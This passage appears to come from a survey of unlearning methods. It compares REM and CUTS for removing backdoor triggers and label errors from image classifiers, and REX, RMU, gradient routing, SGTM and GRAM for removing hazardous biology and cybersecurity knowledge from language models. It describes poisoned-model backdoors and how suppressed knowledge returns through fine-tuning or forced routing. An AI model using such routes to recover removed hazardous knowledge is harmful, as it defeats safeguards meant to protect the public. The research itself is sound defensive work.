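The transformer on SVHN shows no such effect before unlearning. Without any repair, it scored 50.9 at full capacity and 51.0 at half, so using a half-size base model probably favors REM much less there. Schoepf and colleagues didn't report REM on the full-size transformer.

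### Other datasets, smaller masks and practical limits

On Imagenette, which has larger photographs, REM scored 61.0 and SCRUB scored 54.5 when only 100 photographs were corrupted. Utility after REM was 80.3%, up from 79.7% before unlearning.

A second Imagenette run suggests that REM doesn't need many added neurons. The base model kept 90% of the full capacity, leaving 10% for the added neurons, and REM scored 61.4. But that run started from a model trained with Example-Tied Dropout, so it doesn't establish how well so few added neurons would work on an ordinary network.

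With the smaller masks, which activate 5% of the added neurons instead of 20%, REM's score rose from 73.4 to 76.4 on CIFAR-10 and fell from 73.3 to 69.3 on SVHN. These changes are hard to attribute to the masks because the baselines changed too. On CIFAR-10, Potion's score rose from 36.2 to 67.7 and the score without unlearning rose from 31.7 to 46.3. On SVHN, the utility of retrained models dropped by ten points, although retraining an ordinary network doesn't involve masks, so something else about these runs must have been different. REM scored highest on both datasets, but little else can be concluded from these runs.

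REM takes fairly little computation. On CIFAR-10 with a half-capacity model, it took 10.7% of the original training time, compared with 24.7% for Bad Teacher, 14.0% for SCRUB and 9.1% for Potion. Negative Preference Optimization and gradient ascent took only 0.2%, because they never train on the full dataset. Nearly all of REM's time goes into its repair step. REM also has to hold the enlarged network in memory, but this was less of a problem than Potion's importance estimates, which ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte GPU with the transformer.

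REM used the same settings in every test. This counts in its favour because a real team doesn't know the correct labels of the missed photographs, so it couldn't tune the method for healing.

The requirement for the full training set is more restrictive. The team must still have all 50,000 photographs with their original labels, including the bad ones, so a company that bought a trained model or had to delete its data can't use REM. Schoepf and colleagues leave that situation to future work.

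These tests are also small by current standards. CIFAR-10, SVHN and Imagenette each have ten classes, and the trigger is always a visible patch of white pixels. Trap and Replace was tested against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, including nearly invisible ones. Schoepf and colleagues expect REM to hold up on larger datasets because earlier unlearning methods did. Their code is public, but there appears to be no independent replication yet, or any later comparison that includes REM.

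### Subtracting the corruption instead of adding neurons

*Subtract the Corruption* introduces CUTS (Corrective Unlearning in Task Space), a method for teams that no longer have the training data. CUTS adds no neurons and needs no forget set, but the team must know the type of corruption well enough to reproduce it on other images.

CUTS builds on task arithmetic, a way of editing networks by adding and subtracting weight changes. Fine-tuning a network on a task moves its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and the difference $\theta' - \theta$ is called the task vector. Adding this vector to the original weights gives the network the new ability, and subtracting it tends to weaken that ability. CUTS treats the corruption as a task in this sense.

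Suppose the team with the poisoned classifier has lost its training data but knows about the white pixels. It collects 1,000 other photographs, whitens the same corner and labels them all "aeroplane". These form the proxy set. The team then fine-tunes the poisoned classifier on the proxy set, which makes the backdoor stronger, and moves the weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{proxy}} - \theta).$$

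Here $\theta$ are the poisoned weights, $\theta_{\text{proxy}}$ are the weights after fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ (not the discovery rate) sets how far to move the weights. For a trigger, CUTS tries values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 4 and picks the smallest at which at most 1% of the proxy photographs still get the attacker's label.

Choosing $\alpha$ is harder for label errors because there is no single wrong answer to watch for. CUTS instead checks the network's internal features. For each proxy image, it finds the images with the most similar features and counts how many get the same predicted class. This agreement rises as the network separates the classes more cleanly. Agreement would also be perfect if the network predicted the same class for every image, so CUTS subtracts a penalty when too few classes appear among the predictions.

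Both CUTS and REM train the corruption into the network in order to remove it. REM tries to confine the relearned corruption to neurons that can be removed, while CUTS lets it change the whole network and relies on that change being in a direction that good behaviour doesn't depend on.

That seems to hold for networks with strong pretraining, but much less for others. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise for CLIP (an image model pretrained on a very large set of captioned images) and for ResNet-18 trained from random starting weights. With "one-way" errors, all mislabeled images in an affected class get the same wrong label.

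| Label errors | Network | Before | After CUTS | Trained on clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | CLIP | 76.2% | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Random | ResNet-18 | 60.0% | 65.8% | 87.4% |
| One-way | CLIP | 83.1% | 95.5% | 98.4% |
| One-way | ResNet-18 | 74.5% | 79.8% | 88.7% |

Over all the noise levels and datasets tested, CUTS closed 69% of the gap to clean training with CLIP, but only 27% with networks trained from scratch. The simplest alternative, fine-tuning on a small set of correctly labelled images, did slightly worse on average in both cases. It did better than CUTS on Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with real label errors, where it raised accuracy from 66.4% to 71.6% and CUTS reached 69.3%. CUTS used random label errors to approximate the real ones, whose pattern is probably more complicated.

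After fine-tuning on clean images, the backdoor attack still worked on nearly every photograph marked with the trigger. Clean fine-tuning changed the weights in a direction almost at right angles to the change from fine-tuning on the trigger, so it doesn't move the network towards losing the backdoor. This fits REM's design, which removes the trigger in a separate step before the repair begins.

CUTS lowered the attack's success rate to about 2% or less in almost every test. With DINOv3, another strongly pretrained image model, the attack always worked after 2% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. CUTS reduced its success rate to 0.6%, while accuracy fell from 98.6% to 98.1%. With ResNet-18 trained from scratch, CUTS reduced the attack's success rate to 0.9%, but accuracy fell from 90.3% to 69.2%. Potion, using the same proxy photographs, did as well against the attack and kept accuracy at 85.9%.

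The ResNet-18 test is the closest available match to REM's trigger task, with about 1,000 poisoned photographs and a convolutional network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. REM's trigger score of 89 means its utility on that task was at least 89%. However, REM could use the full training set to repair the network, while CUTS had only 1,000 corrupted images.

Nobody has compared REM and CUTS directly. *Subtract the Corruption* cites REM and adopts its idea of regularity, but it compares CUTS only with methods that can work without the training data. The separate results favour REM for a team that still has its data and a small network trained from scratch. CUTS looks more promising for a large pretrained model whose training data is gone, if the team can reproduce the corruption.

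## Can knowledge already in a language model be moved into removable experts?

Removing corrupted labels improves a classifier because the labels are wrong, but hazardous text is usually accurate. Much of what a language model learns from it is ordinary biology or computer science that the model also needs for harmless questions. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory published REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts), a method for separating hazardous knowledge from ordinary knowledge in a finished model. REX copies the parts that the model uses most on hazardous text, trains the model to send such text to the copies, and then deletes them. The deletion lowers scores on hazardous questions, but most of the drop comes from an ordinary unlearning step afterwards, which later fine-tuning can undo.

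### Experts and the router

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. In a conventional model, every token uses all of a layer's weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of each layer is divided into experts, and the router picks a few of them for each token. If $x$ is the token's internal representation when it reaches the layer, the router computes a score $r_i(x)$ for each expert $i$, and the experts' combined output is

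$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}(r(x))} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

Here $\text{TopK}(r(x))$ is the set of the $K$ experts with the highest scores, and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The weights $g_i(x)$ add up to one and are larger for experts with higher scores. The three models in the REX tests use eight experts per token in each layer, and each layer also has a part that processes every token. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 have 256 experts in each of 40 layers, and Gemma 4 has 128 in each of 30 layers.

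Each expert has its own row of weights in the router, so a developer can add or delete an expert without rebuilding the rest. But deleting one existing expert would not remove a subject from the model. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that text from the forget set activates several experts at once in Qwen and DeepSeek models.

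Editing the experts in place can fail in a way that isn't possible in conventional models. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *GRIP* that unlearning often changes the router instead of the experts, because a small change to the router is enough to send hazardous text to other experts. The knowledge remains in the original experts, and someone with access to the weights can force the router to pick them again. In their tests, forcing recovered 11% of the knowledge after standard unlearning and 3% when they restricted how the router could change.

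### WMDP and RMU

Li, Pan and colleagues introduced the usual test of hazardous knowledge and one of the strongest methods for suppressing it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The test has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would be hazardous, so specialists wrote questions about topics that lead up to the dangerous knowledge, are closely related to it or are part of it. As a check, Li and colleagues also tested models on 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to release. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. However, a multiple-choice test can't measure how much a model would help someone over a long project.

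Their method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), works on the model's internal representations. Let $h(t)$ be the representation of token $t$ at a chosen early layer, $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ the same representation before unlearning, $D_f$ the hazardous text and $D_g$ a sample of general text. RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \in D_f}\,\|h(t) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; a\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in D_g}\,\|h(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t)\|^2,$$

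where $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ and $a$ are constants. The first term turns the representation of hazardous text into a long, meaningless vector that the later layers cannot process. The second keeps general text as it was. RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, so whatever the later layers know about the subject is still there.

On Mixtral, an earlier mixture-of-experts model, RMU lowered the biology score from 74.8% to 34.0% but the MMLU score only from 68.2% to 67.1%. The score on MMLU's virology questions fell much more, from 50.0% to 34.3%. The suppression was also easy to reverse. When Li and colleagues took a model treated with an early version of the method and fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity text it was meant to forget, its score recovered.

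### Copying the experts that hazardous text uses most

REX begins by counting how often the router picks each expert. For hazardous text, Jin and colleagues used the collections that accompany WMDP, which for biology means research papers related to the questions. For general text, they used educational web pages. Each expert then gets a score

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{haz}} - f_i^{\text{gen}},$$

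where $f_i^{\text{haz}}$ and $f_i^{\text{gen}}$ are the fractions of hazardous and general tokens for which the router picks it. In each layer, the eight experts with the largest difference become the source experts. Suppose the router picks one expert for 30% of biology tokens and 29% of general tokens, and another for 9% and 1%. The first is busier on biology text, but little of what it does is specific to biology, so REX prefers the second.

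REX copies each source expert, along with its row in the router, and adds a little random noise. It also scales the source experts down by a fixed factor, between 0.3 and 0.7 depending on the model and subject. At full strength, the source experts would compete with their copies for the same tokens, and the separation would take far more training. Setting them to zero would badly damage the model's general ability.

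### Which text updates which experts

Training then continues on a mixture of the two kinds of text, and each kind can change only some of the weights:

$$\text{updated weights} = \begin{cases} \text{new experts and router} & \text{on hazardous text,} \\ \text{original experts and router} & \text{on general text.} \end{cases}$$

Everything else in the model stays fixed. Other researchers devised this gradient rule for pretraining, where, as in GRAM, the aim is to keep the knowledge out of the main network from the start. On general text, REX also takes the new experts out of the router's choice. If $H$ is the set of new experts, the router uses the scores

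$$\tilde r_i(x) = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \in H, \\ r_i(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The original experts therefore have to handle general text alone. They can help process hazardous text, but training on that text doesn't update them, and Jin and colleagues expect these experts' knowledge of the subject to fade as general training continues. This forgetting is a much weaker force than the one in REM, which pushes the base model away from the bad labels. At this stage, REX relies only on the scaling and this forgetting.

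Jin and colleagues did not train the new experts in four of the six settings (three models, two subjects). They set the new experts' learning rate to zero for Qwen3.5 on biology and for all three models on cybersecurity, so hazardous text changed only the router. In those settings, the new experts hold what the source experts held when they were copied, and "relocation" means copying the source experts, weakening the originals and routing hazardous text to the copies.

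### Training the router to separate the text

Two extra losses teach the router which experts to use. The mass loss sets targets for the share of the weight $g_i(x)$ that goes to the new experts. Let $\bar z$ be that share, averaged over the tokens in a batch and over the layers, and write $[a]_+$ for $a$ when it is positive and for zero otherwise. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mass}} = w_h\,[F - \bar z]_+ \ \text{ for hazardous text}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{mass}} = w_g\,[\bar z - C]_+ \ \text{ for general text}.$$

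For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the floor $F$ is 75%, the ceiling $C$ is 2%, and the constants $w_h$ and $w_g$ are 6 and 1. If the new experts get 60% of the weight on a batch of biology text, the penalty is $6 \times 0.15 = 0.9$, and it falls to zero once they get 75%.

A new expert can satisfy the ceiling and still be among the eight that the router picks, as long as its weight is small. The rank loss acts on the selection itself. Let $s_K$ be the $K$-th highest score among the original experts, which a new expert would have to beat to be selected, and let $h_{\max}$ be the highest score of any new expert. Then

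$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_g}\big[\max(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max}))\big].$$

This is zero only when every new expert is at least $\delta = 0.1$ below the cut-off. The router needs this training because the rule that hides the new experts from general text applies only during relocation, and afterwards the router scores all the experts for every token. REX minimises the sum of the usual next-token loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mass}}$ and 30 times $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$.

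The separation was clear but incomplete. On biology text, the new experts' share of the weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity text, it reached only 35–47%. This is probably because the cybersecurity collection is much smaller and relocation used about 7 million tokens of it, compared with about 160 million for biology. In Intern-S2, the new experts still had 20.2% of the weight on general text after relocation for biology, ten times the ceiling.

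It is less clear how much the refinements help. Jin and colleagues tested simpler versions of the method on Intern-S2, which originally scored 83.4% on the biology questions. After the new experts were removed, the score fell to 68.4% with the gradient rule alone and to 64.3% with the full method. Hiding the new experts from general text without the two routing losses gave 70.2%, a slightly smaller drop than with the gradient rule alone. All these versions copied the source experts and scaled them down. That step may have caused much of the drop, but Jin and colleagues didn't test it separately.

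### Where the fall in the score comes from

After relocation, the developer deletes the new experts but keeps a copy of them. RMU then cleans up the remaining experts, again in only three early layers. The table shows how the WMDP score changes through these steps. Its last two columns show the score when the developer puts the deleted experts back into the cleaned model, and when RMU runs with the same settings on the original model without REX.

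| Subject and model | Original | After relocation | Experts deleted | After cleanup | Experts put back | Cleanup alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 80.8 | 41.6 |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 71.0 | 48.5 |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 43.2 | 28.2 | 46.5 | 31.8 |
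| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 58.9 | 57.9 | 45.1 | 26.3 | 52.8 | 30.9 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 38.9 | 30.9 |

Intern-S2's biology score falls by 4.0 points during relocation, 15.1 when the experts are deleted and 34.7 during the RMU cleanup. RMU accounts for about two thirds of that total fall, and for more than half of the fall in every row. Deleting Gemma 4's cybersecurity experts lowers its score by only 1.5 points.

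Intern-S2 scores 33.3% after cleanup alone, so adding REX improves the final score by 3.7 points. The improvement is larger on Qwen3.5 (9.2 points) and Gemma 4 (14.9 points). Deleting the experts and scrambling the early layers evidently remove many of the same answers, so the measured effect of each step depends on which comes first.

Having fewer experts doesn't by itself explain the 15 points that Intern-S2 loses on deletion. Jin and colleagues kept the new experts in the same relocated model and instead deleted eight randomly chosen original experts from every layer. Over five random choices, the biology score averaged 78.9%, barely below the 79.4% before deletion. MMLU accuracy was about 82% either way. This is a fairly easy control to pass, since most of the 256 experts have little to do with biology. A harder control would be to delete the eight source experts from the original model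 without any relocation, which would show whether REX does better than plain pruning.

### What putting the experts back shows

Reattaching the new experts restores the knowledge, which is the best evidence that they hold it. Intern-S2 scores 29.6% after cleanup and 61.9% with the experts reattached, without further training. Qwen3.5, as described earlier, recovers almost completely. The rest of each model is identical with or without the experts, so Jin and colleagues conclude that the experts store the knowledge.

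The way RMU works suggests another explanation. The cleanup scrambles biology text in three early layers, but only in the experts that were present at the time. The reattached experts in those layers are unscrambled, and the router gives them most of the weight on biology text. The text may therefore reach the later layers mostly intact, and the cleanup never changed the original experts there. Those layers still held a good deal of biology knowledge, since Intern-S2 scored 64.3% without the new experts before the cleanup.

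Both explanations could be partly right. Deleting the experts before the cleanup lowered the scores of Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 by 15 to 19 points, so the experts do something that the rest of the model can't immediately replace. But the 48-point recovery on Qwen3.5 is probably too high an estimate of what they store. Reattaching the experts in only the three cleaned layers would help settle this. If that restored most of the score, the experts would mainly be bypassing the scrambling.

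### The cost to biology and health

Jin and colleagues report that deleting the biology experts from Qwen3.5 lowered its MMLU score from 80.1%, measured on the cleaned model with its experts attached, to 77.2%. The original model scored 82.4%, so the whole procedure lowered the score by 5.2 points. It lowered Intern-S2's score by 4.0 points and Gemma 4's by 5.6. Removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered MMLU scores by less, between 0.9 and 2.4 points, but Gemma 4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell from 71.4% to 53.6%. Fine-tuning restored it to 69.9%.

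Most of the biology loss falls on ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the MMLU questions.

| Model | Biology and health: original | After REX | After fine-tuning | Other subjects: original | After REX | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7 | 68.2 | 76.8 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5 | 59.8 | 66.5 | 73.1 | 70.3 | 71.2 |

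A drop of 20 points would be a serious loss for a medical student or a hospital. The drop is understandable because REX's training text contrasts biology papers with general web pages, which teaches the router to recognise biology but not to distinguish dangerous biology from the rest.

Cleanup alone was much more precise on Intern-S2. It left accuracy on the ten subjects at 85.8%, compared with 68.2% for REX, while the two methods' WMDP scores differed by only 3.7 points. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that RMU suppresses answers to the test and leaves related knowledge in the model, whereas REX removes the field as a whole. That may be so, but most developers want to keep harmless medical knowledge. On these figures alone, they would have little reason to choose REX for Intern-S2, so the case for it depends on what happens when someone trains the model further.

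### Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards

Developers usually fine-tune a base model before release, for example to make it follow instructions. With REX, the developer puts the saved experts back, fine-tunes the complete model, and deletes those experts again. One training run yields both a full version for vetted users and a public version. The router should keep sending hazardous text to these experts, so deleting them should also remove whatever the model learns from that text.

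Jin and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, from which they had removed the life-science portions. They compared REX with nine in-place methods, tuning each one separately. RMU's scores before fine-tuning therefore differ from those for the matched cleanup above. The difference is a few points on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 but 19 points on Gemma 4, where the separately tuned version removed much more. The table gives the biology scores before and after fine-tuning for REX and four of the nine methods. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on general text to gradient ascent. PDU flattens the model's predictions on hazardous text while limiting how much the model's loss on general text can rise.

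| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
| REX | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |
| RMU | 44.1 → 78.3 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
| PDU | 47.8 → 81.8 | 54.8 → 82.7 | 69.4 → 78.5 |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 → 82.2 | 66.9 → 83.0 | 28.6 → 77.4 |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 76.4 → 76.0 | 76.9 → 77.6 | 65.0 → 67.8 |

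Before fine-tuning, REX was about as good as the best of the nine, not counting methods that Jin and colleagues excluded for losing more than half their score on at least one test of general ability. REX had the lowest WMDP score in three of the six settings and was within five points of the lowest in the others. After fine-tuning, it had the lowest score in all six. Its lead over the next best method was at least 19.5 points on biology, but ranged from 1.5 to 13.3 points on cybersecurity. On Qwen3.5, REX kept about 80% of its original reduction in the biology score, while RMU kept about 13%.

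Even so, the rebound on Intern-S2 is large. Its score of 55.0% is 30 points above guessing, half the original model's lead. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science portions, so the model can hardly have learned the answers from it. Much of the knowledge must still have been in the remaining weights. Jin and colleagues don't explain why this model rebounds so much more than the other two, but part of the reason may be that its router separated the two kinds of text least well.

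The missing life-science data also makes the paper's explanation of REX's stability less convincing. If the fine-tuning text contains little biology, the router has few biology updates to send to the new experts. Perhaps the experts help because the model already handles biology-like text well with them attached, so repairing the early layers that RMU damaged would barely lower the loss. Without the experts, the damage raises the loss on any such text, and training can easily lower it by repairing those layers.

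### Fine-tuning by someone who doesn't have the experts

The 42.8% for Qwen3.5 applies to a developer who has the deleted experts and can reattach them, which someone who downloads the public model cannot do. Jin and colleagues tested something close to this second case by fine-tuning the cleaned model directly on the same data, without the experts. The table shows the results beside each model's score after deletion but before RMU.

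| Subject and model | Experts deleted, before RMU | Fine-tuned with experts attached | Fine-tuned without them | Cleanup alone, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 62.9 | 42.8 | 63.0 | 78.8 |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 64.3 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 81.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 70.2 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 71.5 |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 43.2 | 27.3 | 35.9 | 43.5 |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 45.1 | 29.8 | 35.9 | 44.7 |
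| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 48.1 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 37.6 |

After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 scored almost exactly the same on biology as they had before the RMU cleanup. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning undid nearly all of RMU's effect but left the effect of deleting the experts, which suggests that the deletion is the durable part of REX. Models given only the cleanup ended about 16 points higher on biology, so REX still gives real protection here, but 63% is far above 42.8%. The other rows fit this explanation less well, since some of RMU's effect survived in them.

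The comparison leaves out a simpler option for the developer's own fine-tuning, which is to fine-tune first and run RMU afterwards. Li and colleagues point out that a company can apply unlearning just before it releases a model. If RMU worked as well on the fine-tuned models as it did on the base models, Qwen3.5 would score about 44% on biology, close to REX's 42.8%. Intern-S2 would score about 37% and Gemma 4 about 29%, both well below REX. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 would probably also keep more of their medical knowledge than with REX, since RMU hardly lowered their MMLU scores. Gemma 4 would not, because RMU cut its accuracy on the ten biology and health subjects to 60.4%, about as low as REX did. A developer using REX could also run a second cleanup after fine-tuning. REX's advantage over the other methods is therefore mainly in what happens after release, where the relevant scores are those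 from fine-tuning without the experts.

The same laboratory has since used REX again, with very similar results. *Safin-1.5* (2026), by the Safin Team, adds one set of 16 experts per layer to a 35-billion-parameter model to hold both biology and cybersecurity knowledge. The original model scored 82.6% on the biology questions. After cleanup and 250 million tokens of fine-tuning, it scored 40.8% if the experts had been attached and 64.0% if they had not. With RMU alone, it scored 81.7%. The team then trained the full model to resist attacks that try to make it answer harmful requests, and deleted the experts again. The public version's biology score rose only slightly, to 43.7%, which suggests that a developer who keeps the experts can update the model more than once.

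Neither team fine-tuned the final public model again, as a user who downloads it would. They also did not fine-tune any REX model on biology papers after deleting its experts, which is the obvious attack. All the fine-tuning without experts used ordinary instruction data, so a user could reach the 63% and 64% scores by accident.

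## What changes when the removable units are reserved before training?

REX adds its experts after the language model has spread its biology knowledge over many other experts, and deleting the new ones leaves much of that knowledge behind. A developer who reserves the removable units before training can decide where the knowledge goes from the first update. The main methods of this kind let labelled text change only a chosen part of the network. In small experiments, deleting that part comes close to never having trained on the text. When many labels are missing, deleting the part works better than leaving the labelled text out of training.

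### Gradient routing

Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error on an example to find out how each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiplied this backward signal by a mask that depends on the example. If $v$ is the output of some part of the network, and $u$ runs over the parts that use $v$ directly, the signal that reaches $v$ from example $i$ is

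$$\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{vu}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v},$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on the example. With every $\alpha$ equal to 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. Setting an $\alpha$ to 0 blocks that path for that example.

In practice the masks sit on the outputs of a few layers. For a neuron with output $a$ and mask $m$, the layer passes on

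$$m\,a + (1 - m)\,\text{stop}(a),$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but counts as a constant during backpropagation. The sum is always $a$, so the mask doesn't affect the prediction. When $m$ is 0, no error signal flows back through the neuron. In Example-Tied Dropout, by contrast, a masked neuron drops out of the prediction as well.

Cloud and colleagues built on this with an unlearning procedure called expand, route, ablate. They add neurons to some layers of an untrained language model and train the whole model from scratch. On chosen words in the unwanted text, the original neurons in those layers learn at a reduced rate, while the added neurons learn normally. After training, they delete the added neurons and fine-tune very briefly on other text to repair the damage. The reduced rate can be negative, which makes the original neurons worse at predicting those words,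 much as REM pushes its base model away from the bad labels.

Cloud and colleagues first tested the procedure in 2024, on a model with only 28 million parameters and a set of simple children's stories. The unwanted stories, a fifth of the total, were those that mentioned a forest, a tree or woodland. The researchers compared the procedure with filtering (training a new model without the labelled tree stories), RMU, and an older design called DEMix. DEMix gives each kind of text its own expert and activates only that expert when processing that text. In this test, one expert handled the labelled tree stories and another handled everything else, and unlearning meant deleting the tree-story expert.

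When every tree story was labelled, gradient routing had no clear advantage. Cloud and colleagues retrained the models on 64 tree stories, and filtering resisted this best. RMU raised the loss most at first, but retraining reversed most of that increase. After accounting for the general damage gradient routing did, it resisted retraining about as well as RMU, and the two together did better than either alone.

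With some labels missing, gradient routing did best both before and after retraining, and beat filtering. Its predictions on the other stories got worse in proportion to the amount of text it routed. DEMix failed unless the labels were complete. When some were missing, deleting the tree expert made the model better at tree stories, because the other expert had learned more from those that were unlabelled.

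Cloud and colleagues also tried a model with 700 million parameters, routing just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on general web text, so the immediate damage was not selective. It became selective only after a short repair on web text and retraining on two examples from the biology collection, which left the loss 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation hardly changed the biology figure (0.17), so the deletion had also affected the model's predictions of other tokens.

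### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking). It reserves a few neurons in every layer and one attention head (a component that lets the model draw on earlier words) as the dedicated units. Training then depends on what the developer knows about each piece of text.

| Text | Units active in the forward pass | Weights that change |
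|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | all | dedicated units only |
| Labelled as general | base model only | base model only |
| Unlabelled | all | all |

For unwanted text, SGTM calculates every weight's update as usual, then discards the updates to the base model. For general text, it switches off the dedicated units, which trains the base model to work without them. The earlier version blocked the error signal at the neurons' outputs, which also distorted the updates in the layers before them. It also left some weights unprotected, including those that carry the neurons' outputs onward.

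Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish, then hid the labels of some Spanish stories. Filtering quickly became less effective when even a few Spanish stories were unlabelled, whereas SGTM got worse slowly. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM's loss on Spanish was close to that of a model trained without Spanish. SGTM learned English more slowly, ending with about the same English loss as the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

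To measure how much Spanish got into the base model anyway, Shilov and colleagues defined leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}.$$

With 20% of the Spanish data unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of the two counts, called leakage, is 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% in the 64-million-parameter model with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

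These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Spanish and English share little vocabulary, so they should be much easier to separate than dangerous and harmless biology. Deleting units can also make a model assign extremely low probabilities to relevant words, which raises the loss even if the model retains the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues correct for this elsewhere in the paper by adjusting the overall probability of each word after training, but they don't do so in the leakage measurements.

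In the harder test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They used labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which put 3.7% of the text under biology. Articles on medicine and the environment also contain a lot of biology, so the labels were imperfect even without added errors. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

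The table lists each method's compute penalty, which is how much less training an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The penalty should be high on biology, which the methods are meant to remove, and low on everything else.

| Text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

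The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the compute they free goes to training on more general text. (The paper gives SGTM's penalty as both 5% and 6%.) SGTM removed more biology knowledge than the weak filter, since its biology result matches 1% of an ordinary training run and the weak filter's matches 5%. But the weak filter kept much more medicine and chemistry, and a developer who cared about those subjects might well prefer it. The case for SGTM is stronger where even a little remaining unwanted knowledge is dangerous.

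The removal held up well in a relearning test. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. An ordinary model treated with RMU reached that level after 13 million biology tokens. The weak filter took 85 million, and SGTM and the strict filter each took 92 million. SGTM's worse general performance might have slowed its relearning, so they repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training that were no better than SGTM at general knowledge. SGTM then took about as long as the weak filter, but its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the biology must have been only shallowly removed.

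With the dedicated units still in place, this model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%, because confining the biology text to so few weights had kept the model from learning it well. This is acceptable if the only goal is to remove the knowledge, but it rules out offering vetted biologists a second version with the units intact. A looser variant, with more dedicated neurons and some shared weights left open to biology text, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after.

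### GRAM's core and modules

GRAM is designed for both versions from the start. Each layer has a large core, which is always active, and one small module per sensitive domain. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input to the layer, $E_1$ the core and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ the modules, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}), \qquad m_1 = 1,$$

where each other $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. There is no router to learn, unlike in REX, because the label on the text determines which module is on. In the main experiment the core had 6,400 neurons per layer and each of the four modules had 640.

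Three settings control the training:

- The *auxiliary factor* sets how often the model trains on text from each sensitive domain. Roland and colleagues repeated the scarce domain text three or four times as often as it naturally occurred.
- The *auxiliary spread* is the probability that a batch of domain text also updates the core. In the main experiment it was 0.5, so the core still learned from about half of the virology batches.
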